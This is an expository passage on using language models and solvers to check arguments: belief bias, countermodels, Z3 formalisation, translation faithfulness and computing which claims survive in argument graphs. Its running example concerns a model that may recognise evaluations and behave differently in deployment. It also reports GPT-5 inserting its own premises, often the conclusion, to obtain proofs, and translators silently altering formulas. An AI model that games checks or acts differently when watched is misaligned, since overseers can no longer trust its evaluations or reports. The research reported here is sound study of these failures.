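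Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem. They measured the effect of a believable conclusion separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged the two, so a general leaning towards either answer cancels out. Qwen2.5-32B, answering immediately, got these shares of the verdicts right:

| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
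|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The average effect was 34.8 points, but it fell to 9.6 points when the model reasoned step by step before answering. For Qwen3-14B, it fell from 21.3 points to 1.4.

To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues took each model's average internal activations over the arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average over those it judged invalid. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space for "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, from single statements. In the two models they examined most closely, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions for other judgements, such as whether a request is harmless, were much less similar to "valid". When the researchers added the "true" direction at certain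 layers while a model was judging an argument, the model often changed its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". They suspect that training data is responsible, because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, which leaves few examples that separate validity from truth.

In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) removed one or two of about 4,000 dimensions in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B. Accuracy on simple "if" arguments fell to roughly chance, while arithmetic and factual knowledge barely suffered. The same dimensions worked for arguments with nonsense words. Contrary to the findings above, these results seem to show that part of the model deals with logic alone. But the English examples couldn't test for belief bias, because their conclusions, such as "the desk is cool", are neither plausible nor implausible on their own. The dimensions may also hold only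 the model's answer, since one dimension can hold a verdict but probably not the reasoning behind it.

Step-by-step reasoning does not always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote logical-looking steps leading to whichever verdict the conclusion's plausibility favoured, though they had only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) for reasoning. Poddar and colleagues also found no benefit from asking for step-by-step reasoning, but their prompt demanded a one-word answer, which left little room for such reasoning.

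The bias was still common enough in 2026 for SemEval, an annual set of competitions in language processing, to devote a task to it. One entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), reports a strong bias in the small model Qwen 3 4B. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score on one part of the task by using a language model to help identify the form of each syllogism, then looking the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones instead of asking the model for a verdict.

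### Why nonsense words made little difference

In LogicSkills, the average validity score was barely higher in Carroll's nonsense vocabulary (84.4 percent) than in English (83.0 percent). If believable content distorted the models' judgement, nonsense words ought to have helped more.

The likely reason is that the English sentences had almost as little content as the nonsense ones. They were about people called Hazel and Lewis, and donkeys that chased monkeys. Nobody knows whether Hazel kicked Lewis, so no prior belief could bias the verdict. The result suggests that models can follow the form of an argument even when the words are unfamiliar, but not that they are safe from belief bias on topics they have read about. The conclusions in a real argument graph are nearly always about such topics.

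A quick way to test a suspicious verdict is to replace the argument's key terms with invented ones and ask the model again. The step from P1 and P2 to C1 becomes "every blarg that zimmed also glorped; this blarg zimmed; so this blarg glorped". If the verdict changes, the argument's content probably influenced one of the two answers. The test works only for arguments that are valid because of their form. "Anna is a widow, so Anna has been married" depends on what "widow" means, so it would no longer be valid with invented terms.

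### What "follows" means in ordinary prose

Everyday arguments pose a further difficulty because people's judgments about what follows sometimes differ from textbook logic. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) collected 200 short inferences in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, including many where the two differ. Most people would accept "you may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake", but it is invalid in standard logics of permission. "You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie" is valid in those logics but sounds absurd.

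The four reasoning models tested were almost perfect where everyday judgement and formal logic agreed. Where the two differed, the models tended to follow formal logic. Asking them to apply everyday standards only partly changed this, while asking them to apply strict formal logic worked well.

Formal logic is the right standard for a validity check, so this tendency mostly suits an argument graph. But it can mislead when a premise is loosely worded. Suppose a policy says that customers may export or delete their data, and the argument concludes that they may delete it. A strict model could mark the step invalid, although the policy's author almost certainly meant that they may do either. The best fix is to rewrite the premise as two permissions.

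A strict verdict is also not very informative about ordinary essays, because most of their steps are defeasible and "invalid" is nearly always correct. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a writing tool that uses a model to give this kind of verdict on each claim in an essay. The prompt also requests an explanation of what the evidence would need in order to be valid, which is more useful to a writer than the verdict. It does not request a countermodel.

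### Asking for a countermodel

Instead of asking "is this step valid?", a user can ask the model for a countermodel. For the step from C1 (the model refused the harmful requests in the evaluation) to C2 (it will refuse harmful requests in deployment), a good answer would be:

> All the harmful requests in the evaluation were in English, and the model refused every one. After release, a customer asks in Welsh for help stealing a neighbour's identity, and the model helps.

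A person can check this by asking whether C1 is true in the story, whether C2 is false in it, and whether the story holds together without changing what any of the words mean. The answer to all three is yes, so the step is invalid.

A program needs the same story in a stricter form. Two requests are enough, r1 from the evaluation and r2 from the customer:

```
requests      = {"r1", "r2"}
harmful       = {"r1", "r2"}
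in_evaluation = {"r1"}
in_deployment = {"r2"}
refused       = {"r1"}

C1 = all(r in refused for r in requests
         if r in harmful and r in in_evaluation)
C2 = all(r in refused for r in requests
         if r in harmful and r in in_deployment)

print(C1, C2)    # True False
```

The program confirms that C1 can be true while C2 is false, as long as the two formulas express what the developer meant, which a person still has to judge.

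Asking for a countermodel is also a good test of the valid step from P1 and P2 to C1. No countermodel exists, so any that a model offers must contain a mistake. For example, the countermodel might describe a model that passed the evaluation but answered one of the harmful requests, which makes P1 false as well as C1. A false premise was also the usual fault in the failed countermodels that Rabern and colleagues collected.

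Mathematicians check counterexamples to conjectures in much the same way. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests language models on research conjectures, includes a prompt that tells an LLM reviewer to confirm from the original definitions that a proposed counterexample meets every hypothesis and that the conclusion fails for it. The reviewer can't reject the example just because the accompanying derivation is flawed, since the example may work anyway. Similarly, a reader checking a countermodel in plain words should test the situation itself and can ignore the language model's explanation of it.

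Some systems already divide the work like this. In *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026), a language model suggests specific inputs on which an optimised program might misbehave. Fixed software then tries to turn each suggestion into a formal proof and, if this fails, returns the error messages to the model. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to propose counterexamples and prove them formally.

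A countermodel is worth more than a verdict because its value does not depend on which model produced it. A reader who accepts a verdict is relying on the model's track record, including its belief bias and its rate of false acceptance. GPT-4o produced a countermodel only one time in ten, but each of those was as conclusive as one from o3. A countermodel can also show what the argument lacks. The Welsh customer example identifies P4, the implicit premise that the evaluation included every kind of harmful request that customers will make. It is therefore better to ask for the most ordinary countermodel the model can produce. A countermodel in which a solar flare scrambles the model's memory would also prove the step invalid, but the developer would learn much less about the risk from it.

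### When no countermodel turns up

If a model looks for a countermodel and finds none, the step may be valid, or the model may have missed one. GPT-4o missed nine out of ten in LogicSkills, even though every countermodel problem had a solution with at most three objects. Stronger models fail on harder problems. In *ComBench* (2026), a test of olympiad combinatorics, the best models built a working example in only 75.0 percent of attempts.

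Checking more cases can't prove that a claim holds in every case. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Opus 5.5 correctly judged that two versions of a graphics program were equivalent, but claimed in the process that two variables, x and y, would match across the versions at a certain point. A single run refuted this, because at that point x was 0 in one version and 5 in the other, though y was 0 in both. Even a thousand matching runs would not have proved the claim, since the next run might be different.

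Even a search of every finite world can fail to expose an invalid argument. One such argument starts from the premises that everything has something above it and that whatever is above a thing is also above everything below that thing. It concludes that something is above itself. The conclusion is true in every finite world where the premises are true, because a chain that keeps going up must eventually return to something it has already passed. But if "above" means "greater than" and the things are whole numbers, both premises are true and the conclusion is false, since no number is greater than itself. A program that tried only finite worlds would never find this countermodel. Rabern and colleagues avoided the problem by using a restricted logic in which every invalid argument has a finite countermodel. In general, showing that a step is valid requires a proof, which a solver can often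 find once someone has translated the step into logic.

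## What does translating an argument into logic and running a solver guarantee?

Once the premises and the conclusion are formulas, a solver can prove that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the formulas mean what the author's sentences meant. A wrong translation can therefore make a bad argument pass or a good one fail.

### The procedure

Putting an argument into logic starts with a vocabulary, which is a list of symbols and their meanings. A person or, often, a language model then translates every sentence into a formula that uses only those symbols. A solver searches for a situation in which the premises and the negation of the conclusion are all true. If there isn't one, the conclusion follows from the premises.

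The developer's argument needs one name and three properties:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | this model |
| Passed(x) | x passed the evaluation |
| RefusedTest(x) | x refused the harmful requests in the evaluation |
| RefusesLater(x) | x will refuse harmful requests in deployment |

In the formulas, ∀x means "for anything x", → means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not".

```
P1   ∀x (Passed(x) → RefusedTest(x))
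P2   Passed(m)
C1   RefusedTest(m)
C2   RefusesLater(m)
```

To check the step from P1 and P2 to C1, the solver receives P1, P2 and ¬C1. P1 applies to everything, so if m passed, m refused. P2 is that m passed, so m refused, which contradicts ¬C1. The three formulas can't all be true together, so the solver returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means the step is valid.

For the step from C1 to C2, the solver receives C1 and ¬C2. Nothing in the formulas connects refusing in the test with refusing later, so the solver can make RefusedTest true of m and RefusesLater false of m. It reports "sat" and prints this countermodel, which is the story of the Welsh customer without the details.

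Both checks take a few lines with Z3, a widely used solver:

```
from z3 import *

AIModel = DeclareSort("AIModel")
m, x = Consts("m x", AIModel)
Passed       = Function("Passed", AIModel, BoolSort())
RefusedTest  = Function("RefusedTest", AIModel, BoolSort())
RefusesLater = Function("RefusesLater", AIModel, BoolSort())

P1 = ForAll(x, Implies(Passed(x), RefusedTest(x)))
P2 = Passed(m)
C1 = RefusedTest(m)
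C2 = RefusesLater(m)

solve(P1, P2, Not(C1))    # no solution: the step is valid
solve(C1, Not(C2))        # prints a countermodel
```

A solver can also return "unknown", often because it ran out of time, and this is not evidence against the step. No program can settle every question in first-order logic, so some checks will always end in "unknown".

The vocabulary limits what the formulas can express. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three acceptable translations of "every student passed some exam". One of them uses a single property, "passed some exam", and so can't record which exam a student passed. The vocabulary above is too coarse in the same way. It has no symbols for requests, so it can't express the implicit premises P3 (in deployment, the model will respond to each kind of request as it did in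 the evaluation) and P4 (the evaluation included every kind of harmful request that customers will make). A finer vocabulary can, with ∧ for "and" and ∃s for "there is an s":

```
C1   ∀r (Harmful(r) ∧ InTest(r) → Refuses(m, r))
P3   ∀r ∀s (InUse(r) ∧ InTest(s) ∧ SameKind(r, s)
            ∧ Refuses(m, s) → Refuses(m, r))
P4   ∀r (Harmful(r) ∧ InUse(r)
            → ∃s (Harmful(s) ∧ InTest(s) ∧ SameKind(r, s)))
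C2   ∀r (Harmful(r) ∧ InUse(r) → Refuses(m, r))
```

With C1, P3 and P4 as premises, the answer for C2 changes to "unsat", so the two implicit premises do close the gap.

### What the guarantee covers

"Unsat" means that the conclusion formula is true in every situation in which the premise formulas are true. This holds whatever the symbols stand for. If Passed meant "is a whale" and RefusedTest meant "is a mammal", the solver would return the same answer for the step to C1. As Brunello and colleagues point out, a symbol's name is only a hint to the reader, and renaming every symbol leaves the logic unchanged. The result therefore can't show that anyone chose the right meanings for the symbols.

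The result carries over to the original text if, under the vocabulary's meanings, no premise formula is stronger than its sentence and the conclusion formula is not weaker than its sentence. The formulas don't have to match their sentences exactly. For example, the formula for P3 covers only refusals, while its sentence covers every kind of response. The result still carries over, because whatever follows from the weaker formula also follows from the stronger sentence.

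Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. If the "every" in P1 overstates a remark about how such models generally behave, the solver accepts a step to C1 that the developer's words don't support. A reviewer with little time should therefore look first for premises that the translation strengthened and conclusions that it weakened.

If the premises contradict each other, every conclusion follows from them, because no situation makes them all true. For example, if the graph also contained a report that some model had passed after answering a harmful request, that report would contradict P1, and a solver given both would accept C2, its denial and any other conclusion. Running the solver on the premises alone checks for this. The result should be "sat", meaning they are consistent.

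Translators can introduce such contradictions. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered correct steps from mathematical solutions to make them wrong, then had eight language models translate both versions into Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that software can check. One altered step involved the equation 3^x = 5 and had 51 in place of the original 45. A translator called Kimina made x a real number in the correct version but a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the false claim followed automatically. Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". It was common in the four models trained specifically for translation, and the ones that handled correct steps best did it most. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less.

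The premises can also change after the translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had models translate a problem in one stage and prove the result in a second. The formulas were supposed to stay the same between stages, but GPT-5 added premises of its own 107 times in the second. Of the 105 additions that the researchers analysed, 59 were the conclusion itself. Comparing the formulas before and after proving reveals these additions, so saving a copy before the second stage is worthwhile. When GPT-5 translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found no sign that it systematically distorted its translations to get a proof.

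### When one word has two meanings

A translation can also go wrong although each formula looks fine beside its own sentence. People use "positive" both for numbers above zero and for numbers that are merely not negative, as Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) note in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*. Suppose a report on a model's evaluation argues as follows:

- N1: The number of harmful requests that this model answered is positive.
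- N2: If the number of harmful requests that this model answered is positive, this model is unsafe to release.
- N3: This model is unsafe to release.

N1 comes from the manual of the testing software, where it means only that the count never has a minus sign. N2 is the company's release rule, and there "positive" means at least one. A translator sees the same word twice and uses the same symbol twice, with n for the count:

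```
N1   Positive(n)
N2   Positive(n) → Unsafe(m)
N3   Unsafe(m)
```

The solver finds that N1, N2 and ¬N3 can't all be true, so it accepts the argument as valid. But if the model answered no harmful requests, n is 0. N1 is then true as the manual meant it and N2 is still a sensible rule, but N3, the unfavorable conclusion about the model, may well be false.

The solver made no mistake about the formulas, since the argument is valid on either meaning, provided that "positive" keeps that meaning throughout. But then one of the premises is no longer believable:

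| Meaning of "positive" | N1 when n is 0 | N2 | Does N3 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero in both premises | False | Sensible | Yes |
| Zero or above in both premises | True | Condemns every model | Yes |
| Zero or above in N1, above zero in N2 | True | Sensible | No |

With a separate formula for each meaning, N1 becomes n ≥ 0 and N2 becomes n > 0 → Unsafe(m). The solver then returns "sat" with n = 0 as the countermodel.

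Logicians call this fault equivocation. It is easy to see with numbers and harder with a word like "safe", which can mean "passed the safety tests" in one premise and "will not hurt anyone" in the next. The GAAR engine's first draft of the abortion argument had the same fault. Its vocabulary, which Ryu and colleagues print in full, defines one symbol as "we allow/should allow", so the solver accepted an inference from what people do allow to what they should allow. After the faithfulness judge objected, the next draft used two symbols.

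The slash in that entry was a warning sign, because each symbol needs a single written meaning. A reviewer can test that meaning by substituting it for the word wherever the word occurs. Here the substitution produces "The number of harmful requests that this model answered is above zero," which is plainly not what the manual meant.

### How well can anyone check the translation?

The published results seem to differ widely. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) found that two small language models rejected hardly any bad translations, while *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) got much better results from a larger model. A human expert found almost nothing wrong with the translations that Ryu and colleagues sampled from GAAR.

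| Source | What the language model did | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Katz | Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini judged translations | Long sentences, most of them mistranslated | Accepted 97.8% and 96.2% of correct translations; rejected 4.8% and 10.5% of incorrect ones |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B judged mathematical statements in Lean | Mostly textbook exercises | 84.5% of verdicts right |
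| Ryu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated | 209 sentences from GAAR's own reconstructions | 99.0% of translations right |

The two small judges accepted nearly everything, so their approval was almost no evidence that a translation was correct. Only 23.1 percent of the translations in that test were correct, and at the rates in the table, about 24 percent of those that either judge accepted would be. The test was meant to be hard, with seven to ten properties or relations in each sentence, and Clark and Katz chose small models because they are cheap to run. A third small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rejected 97.8 percent of wrong formulas for the short sentences in an older benchmark, but only 49.9 percent for the long ones.

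The larger judge in *ProofPatch* made the opposite kind of mistake on hard material, flagging faithful statements as unfaithful to the original. Its flags were correct 90.5 percent of the time on textbook exercises, but only 51.3 percent of the time (40 out of 78) on graduate-level statements. Part of the fall may reflect a smaller share of unfaithful statements among the graduate-level items, which lowers this figure even for an equally good judge. Across all the material, the judge caught 87.2 percent of the unfaithful statements.

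GAAR's 99.0 percent instead measures how accurately a model translates individual sentences into logic. These sentences were easy to translate because Sonnet 4.5 had already rewritten the argument as a list of tidy premises and could choose whatever vocabulary suited them. The figure doesn't count any distortion introduced by that rewriting. The error rate is also higher per argument than per sentence. An average reconstruction has about eight premises and a conclusion, so if errors are independent, about 9 percent of such arguments contain at least one wrong formula.

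Human translations are also an unreliable standard. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) audited 275 entries from FOLIO, a benchmark with expert-written formulas. They found wrong formulas in 42.5 percent of the entries, including some where a symbol changed meaning between premises of the same story. Most of the wrong formulas were well formed but misrepresented the sentence. After the corrections, the measured accuracy of one model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 50.9 to 74.2 percent, so many of its apparent errors were due to mistakes in the answer key. The two auditors, both trained in logic, initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1 percent of the formulas.

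Software can check some translations into logic without a language model. FOL-Proof uses a hand-built grammar of English to list the possible readings of a sentence, and fixed rules to turn each reading into a formula. A solver then tests whether the translation is equivalent to any of these formulas. On 2,000 long sentences, half of them paired with a formula containing one planted error, it got every answer right. In a separate test on translations by language models, its only errors came from ambiguity. For example, it would accept "no model is safe" as a translation of "some model is not safe", a reading that the grammar permits but few speakers would intend.

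The rules achieve that accuracy by handling only a controlled fragment of English, and they need adapting to each new kind of text. On one benchmark of simple facts and rules, FOL-Proof certified every sentence in only about a quarter of the problems. It would also probably miss the shift in the meaning of "positive", because it checks each sentence separately and matches symbols to the words in the text.

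Checks on the formula alone catch few unfaithful translations. ProofPatch searches Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory premises and premises that the proof doesn't need. Of the 47 flags for a counterexample or a contradiction, 45 identified a real fault. But all the checks together found only about 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent statements about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the original text could reveal.

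Even that comparison can fail when the judge is a strong model. In one problem that Kim and colleagues examined, the model DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and Claude Opus 4.5, acting as judge, did not detect the error.

### When a good step fails

A check may also fail because the translation is wrong. In *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), language models proved theorems in ordinary mathematical prose and wrote a Lean version of every step. Lean checked the formal steps, and another model sorted the failures into mathematical errors and formalisation errors, such as applying a rewriting rule in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 5 then reviewed a sample of the failed steps without seeing the other model's classifications.

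Just over a third of the failed steps failed because of formalisation problems, and Opus 5 judged 77 to 93 percent of these sound, depending on the type of error. Even in the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical error, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. When it reviewed whole proofs, it disputed only 1 of the 52 that the system had labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. Opus 5 may have missed some errors, so these figures could overstate how many sound steps failed. Still, a pass was clearly much better evidence that the reasoning was sound than a failure was that it was wrong.

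*MAGENTA*, a system that Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) built to solve competition problems, uses a language model to distinguish mathematical errors from encoding errors. The system works out an answer in prose, translates the problem and answer into a Lean statement, and tries to prove the statement. When a proof fails, Lean can locate the failure, but its output doesn't show whether the mathematics is false or a correct argument is badly encoded, so the language model reads the whole attempt and decides. The system then rewrites only the formal proof if the encoding is at fault, or derives a new answer if the mathematics is. In one problem, the first answer contained π⁷ instead of π⁶, which no change to the Lean code could have corrected.

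To guard against proofs of the wrong statement, another judge compares each Lean statement with the original problem before the proving starts. Without that judge, the system produced proofs for 11 of 30 problems, and five of them certified a wrong answer. With it, the system produced 19 proofs, and none did. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft" certificate because it still depends on a language model's reading of the problem.

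For a step in an argument graph, a "sat" answer is easier to diagnose than a failed Lean proof because it comes with a countermodel. A reviewer can put the countermodel into words and ask whether the situation it describes could happen, as it could for the step to C2. If the solver returns "sat" for "Anna is a widow, so Anna has been married", the countermodel describes a widow who has never been married. This is impossible, so the fault is in the translation, which left out what "widow" means. Adding the premise "every widow has been married" fixes it.

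### Arguments that resist formalisation

Arguments that apply explicit rules to particular cases, like the step to C1, translate well. Ambiguous sentences are harder to translate. Brunello and colleagues judged 17.8 percent of the FOLIO entries ambiguous, and 51 percent of a sample from MALLS, a benchmark that GPT-4 generated. For example, "Every tester reported a fault" may mean that they all reported the same fault or that each reported a fault, possibly a different one. The conclusion "There is a fault that every tester reported" follows only on the first reading. It is safest to run the solver on both readings and consult the author if the answers differ.

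Claims that allow exceptions cause a different problem. First-order logic can express "every" and "some" but not "most", so it has no faithful formula for "most models behave in deployment as they did in evaluation". Using "every" instead makes the premise too strong, while "some" makes it nearly useless. Richer logics and probability can express such claims, but then the conclusion usually holds only for most cases or with some probability.

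Arguments from analogy are easy to formalise, but the solver then checks very little. GAAR's final version of the abortion argument has a symbol for "relevantly similar", but the solver attaches no meaning to it. The formula therefore doesn't settle whether contraception and abortion are relevantly similar, which is what the two sides disagree about.

A solver can accept a bad step when an argument reports what someone knows or believes. Suppose an auditor knows that Model A passed, and Model A is the model that leaked a password. The auditor may not have heard about the leak, so it doesn't follow that the auditor knows the leaky model passed. But if the translator treats "the auditor knows that x passed" as an ordinary property of x, the solver will accept that step, because Model A and the leaky model are the same thing. Logics of knowledge avoid this error, provided that the translator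 recognises the need for one.

Defeasible steps fit this method worst. The solver returns "sat" for the step from C1 to C2, just as it would if the developer had offered no evidence, so the result doesn't show that C1 is some reason to believe C2. Adding the undercutter U, that the model can detect when someone is evaluating it, to the premises doesn't change the answer for either step. U's effect on the argument appears only in the graph, as an attack on the link between C1 and C2.

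## Can a model check the structure of a whole graph and work out which claims survive?

A language model can check the structure of a small graph and work out which claims survive attack, but ordinary software does both exactly. Models find nearly all the structural faults deliberately added to a graph, but they also report faults in graphs that have none. They usually get most claims right when working out which ones survive, but a single mistake can reverse the result for the main conclusion.

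### Finding planted faults

Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared an LLM reviewer with a validator on 112 short texts that human annotators had turned into graphs. They converted the graphs to a fixed format and planted one fault in each of 404 copies. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, checked every graph three times.

| Planted fault | Faulty graphs | Flagged in at least one run | Flagged in all three |
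|---|---|---|---|
| A required field is missing | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Two items have the same identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| A link points to something that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| A claim supports itself through a cycle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The score for cycles is impressive because a model has to follow links across the graph to find one, whereas it can spot a missing field by looking in one place. But these graphs had only three to ten nodes. Earlier research found that models get worse at such tasks as graphs grow, so the result may not hold for a graph of a hundred claims.

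The reviewer did worse on the 112 graphs without planted faults. It flagged 11 of them (9.8 percent), and for 6.2 percent its verdict changed between runs on identical input. Undercutters caused some of these problems. The format stores an undercutter as an "exception", a premise that blocks the step it belongs to. Although the prompt explained this, the reviewer sometimes treated the exception as support and reported that the argument defeated itself. It flagged 13.8 percent of the graphs with exceptions and 5.6 percent of the others.

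False alarms at this rate are a nuisance when most graphs are correct. Suppose 5 graphs in every 100 have a structural fault. The reviewer would flag about five faulty graphs and nine correct ones, so nearly two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. If another model repaired every flagged graph, it would mostly be rewriting correct ones.

The validator caught all 404 faults and raised no false alarms. It took about a millisecond per graph, compared with 2.8 seconds for the reviewer. Its perfect score was guaranteed because the planted faults violated the rules it enforces. Its practical advantages are that it always gives the same answer and reports exactly where the fault is. It can still have bugs, and Bąba and Chudziak point out that even mature proof checkers have accepted invalid proofs.

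A validator also enforces only the rules that somebody wrote down. In a second experiment, Gemini built graphs of the same texts itself. The format listed the permitted values for some fields, such as the type of each statement, and the model never used any others. The field for the argumentation scheme accepted any text, with an informal instruction to choose from Walton's catalogue. In 27 arguments across 24 of the 112 graphs, the model entered something that isn't a scheme, such as "undercutter_argument", which is a kind of attack. The validator had no list to compare these entries with, and the reviewer had no criterion to apply, so neither could catch them.

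The remedy is to specify the permitted values in the format. For the developer's argument, one field that needs this is the type of each step, which must be either valid or defeasible. If a model could leave the type blank or invent a third one, the software in the next stage couldn't determine which steps an undercutter can attack.

### An order for the checks

Bąba and Chudziak propose running the cheap, exact checks first, so that the expensive and less reliable ones have less to do.

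1. **Validator.** It checks every graph for missing fields, bad links, cycles and stray nodes, and confirms that the text of each statement appears in the source. A graph that fails goes back to the model that drafted it, with the location of the fault.
2. **Solver.** This does a different job from the solvers that check validity. It computes which claims survive attack. If it can't evaluate the graph, it blocks it. If the main claim fails to survive, it flags the graph for the next stage.
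3. **LLM reviewer.** It judges what exact software can't, chiefly whether the graph matches the text, and it sees the solver's findings while it does so.
4. **Debate between models.** This happens only when the system is uncertain. Earlier work by the same researchers found that debate helped with low-confidence answers, but with confident ones it introduced doubt and did not improve accuracy.
5. **A person.** Whatever the debate leaves unresolved goes to a human.

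The first stage would reject implicit premises, which by definition don't appear in the source, unless the graph marks them as additions. When the second stage flags a main claim that doesn't survive, the model may have drawn an attack link in the wrong direction, or the author's argument may really fail.

This order of stages is still a proposal. Bąba and Chudziak tested only the validator and the reviewer, with one model and one collection of texts, and haven't yet built the solver stage. Running a millisecond check before a slower one is clearly sensible. The last two stages are more doubtful because they depend on the system detecting its own uncertainty. If the reviewer misreads the text but reports high confidence, the graph never reaches a person.

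### Calculating which claims survive

The solver needs a rule for survival. The most cautious of the standard rules, grounded semantics, comes from the theory that Dung (1995) set out in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It starts by accepting every argument that has no attackers. It then accepts every argument whose attackers all face an attack from something already accepted, and repeats this until nothing changes. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives the procedure as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

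```
E0   = nothing
Ek+1 = every argument a such that each attacker of a
       has an attacker in Ek
```

An argument that is never accepted is defeated if an accepted argument attacks it, and undecided otherwise. The procedure always ends with exactly one answer. Every round except the last adds at least one argument, so the procedure is quick even on large graphs, unlike the search under preferred semantics.

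The nodes in Dung's theory are whole arguments, so a graph of claims must be converted first. ASPIC+, a general framework for doing this, builds arguments by chaining premises and inference steps. Besides undercutting, it allows undermining, which attacks a premise, and rebutting, which attacks a conclusion. The course *Argumentation theory* (Vesic and Doder, 2024) explains that an argument cannot undermine an axiom, which is a premise the graph treats as beyond dispute, or rebut the conclusion of a valid step.

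In the developer's argument, P1 and P2 support C1 (this model refused the harmful requests in the evaluation). C1 defeasibly supports C2 (the model will refuse harmful requests in deployment), but U (the model can tell when someone is evaluating it) undercuts that step.

In round 1, the procedure accepts P1, P2, C1 and U because nothing attacks them. In round 2, it could accept C2 only if an accepted argument attacked U. None does, so the procedure stops and C2 is defeated. C2 could still be true, but the graph contains no surviving reason for it.

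Now suppose the developer replies with R, the claim that this model could not tell test requests from real ones in a blind trial. R is a reason to think U is false, but a defeasible one, because the trial may have been too small. In ASPIC+, the argument from R undermines U, and U, if true, rebuts the conclusion drawn from R. Which attack succeeds depends on how someone has ranked U against the argument from R.

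If the blind trial is better evidence than whatever U was based on, only the attack on U succeeds. Round 1 then accepts P1, P2, C1 and R, along with R's conclusion that the model can't recognise a test. Round 2 accepts C2, because an accepted claim now attacks its only attacker. But if nobody has ranked the two pieces of evidence, both attacks succeed, so neither U nor its denial is accepted and C2 is left undecided.

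| Claim | No reply to U | Reply R, ranked above U | Reply R, unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 and C1 | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| R | Not in the graph | Survives | Survives |
| U | Survives | Defeated | Undecided |
| C2 | Defeated | Survives | Undecided |

The unranked case also shows why the choice of semantics matters. Preferred semantics selects the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves against every attack. Here there are two such sets, one containing U and the other containing C2. C2 is therefore defensible, but it doesn't hold on every reasonable view because it is in only one of the sets.

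ASPIC+ also leaves open how to rank long arguments. Under the last-link principle, only the last defeasible steps of the two arguments being compared count. Under the weakest-link principle, a weak premise or an early weak step can count as well. An argument that starts weakly but has a strong last step can therefore win under last-link and lose under weakest-link. A tool that reports that C2 "survives" should also state which semantics and ranking it used, because the same claims can produce any of the three results.

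### When nearly right is wrong

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models do this calculation without a solver. The benchmark has 1,440 problems of twelve kinds, written in ASPIC+ with meaningless names such as "ko9" for the claims. The open-source program PyArg computed the answers, and a second, independently written program gave every claim the same status.

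Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 18 models, solving 82.4 percent of the problems completely at its highest reasoning setting. It did much worse on two kinds of problem that matter for checking a graph. It got the whole list right only 61.7 percent of the time when asked for the status of each claim in a list, although its average partial credit was 97.1 out of 100. It was fully right 57.5 percent of the time when diagnosing why a claim fails to survive, with partial credit of 93.6.

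A diagnosis has to give the claim's status and every point where its support fails, with the attacker and the type of attack. Sometimes it must also explain why an attacker survives a counterattack. In one example, a claim's support fails at three points: an undermined premise, an undercut step and a rebutted conclusion. The attackers of the step and the conclusion both survive counterattacks. An answer that omits one of the three points gets most of the credit, but if an author fixes only the two faults it lists, the claim may still be defeated.

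The same goes for a list of statuses. In the example with R ranked above U, a model that wrongly called C2 defeated but got the other five claims right would score 83 percent, yet C2 is the only claim that settles whether the argument for release succeeds. The developer couldn't tell from the answer which status was wrong.

Models also tend to make mistakes where they matter most. Deveci and colleagues analysed 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, excluding Gemini. In 19 of them, the models were less accurate on claims with longer derivations, and in 16, on claims whose correct status was "undecided". The main conclusion of an argument usually has the longest derivation in the graph, and it is undecided whenever two equally good objections block each other.

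More reasoning helped most models with diagnosis. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 27.5 percent at its lowest reasoning setting to 50.0 percent at its highest. But Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 57.5 percent, although its overall score rose from 61.5 to 82.4 percent. This may be because the model understood one of the rules differently from the task's designers, in which case the diagnosis score understates its ability. The benchmark covers Gemini, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, but not Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the best current models may do better.

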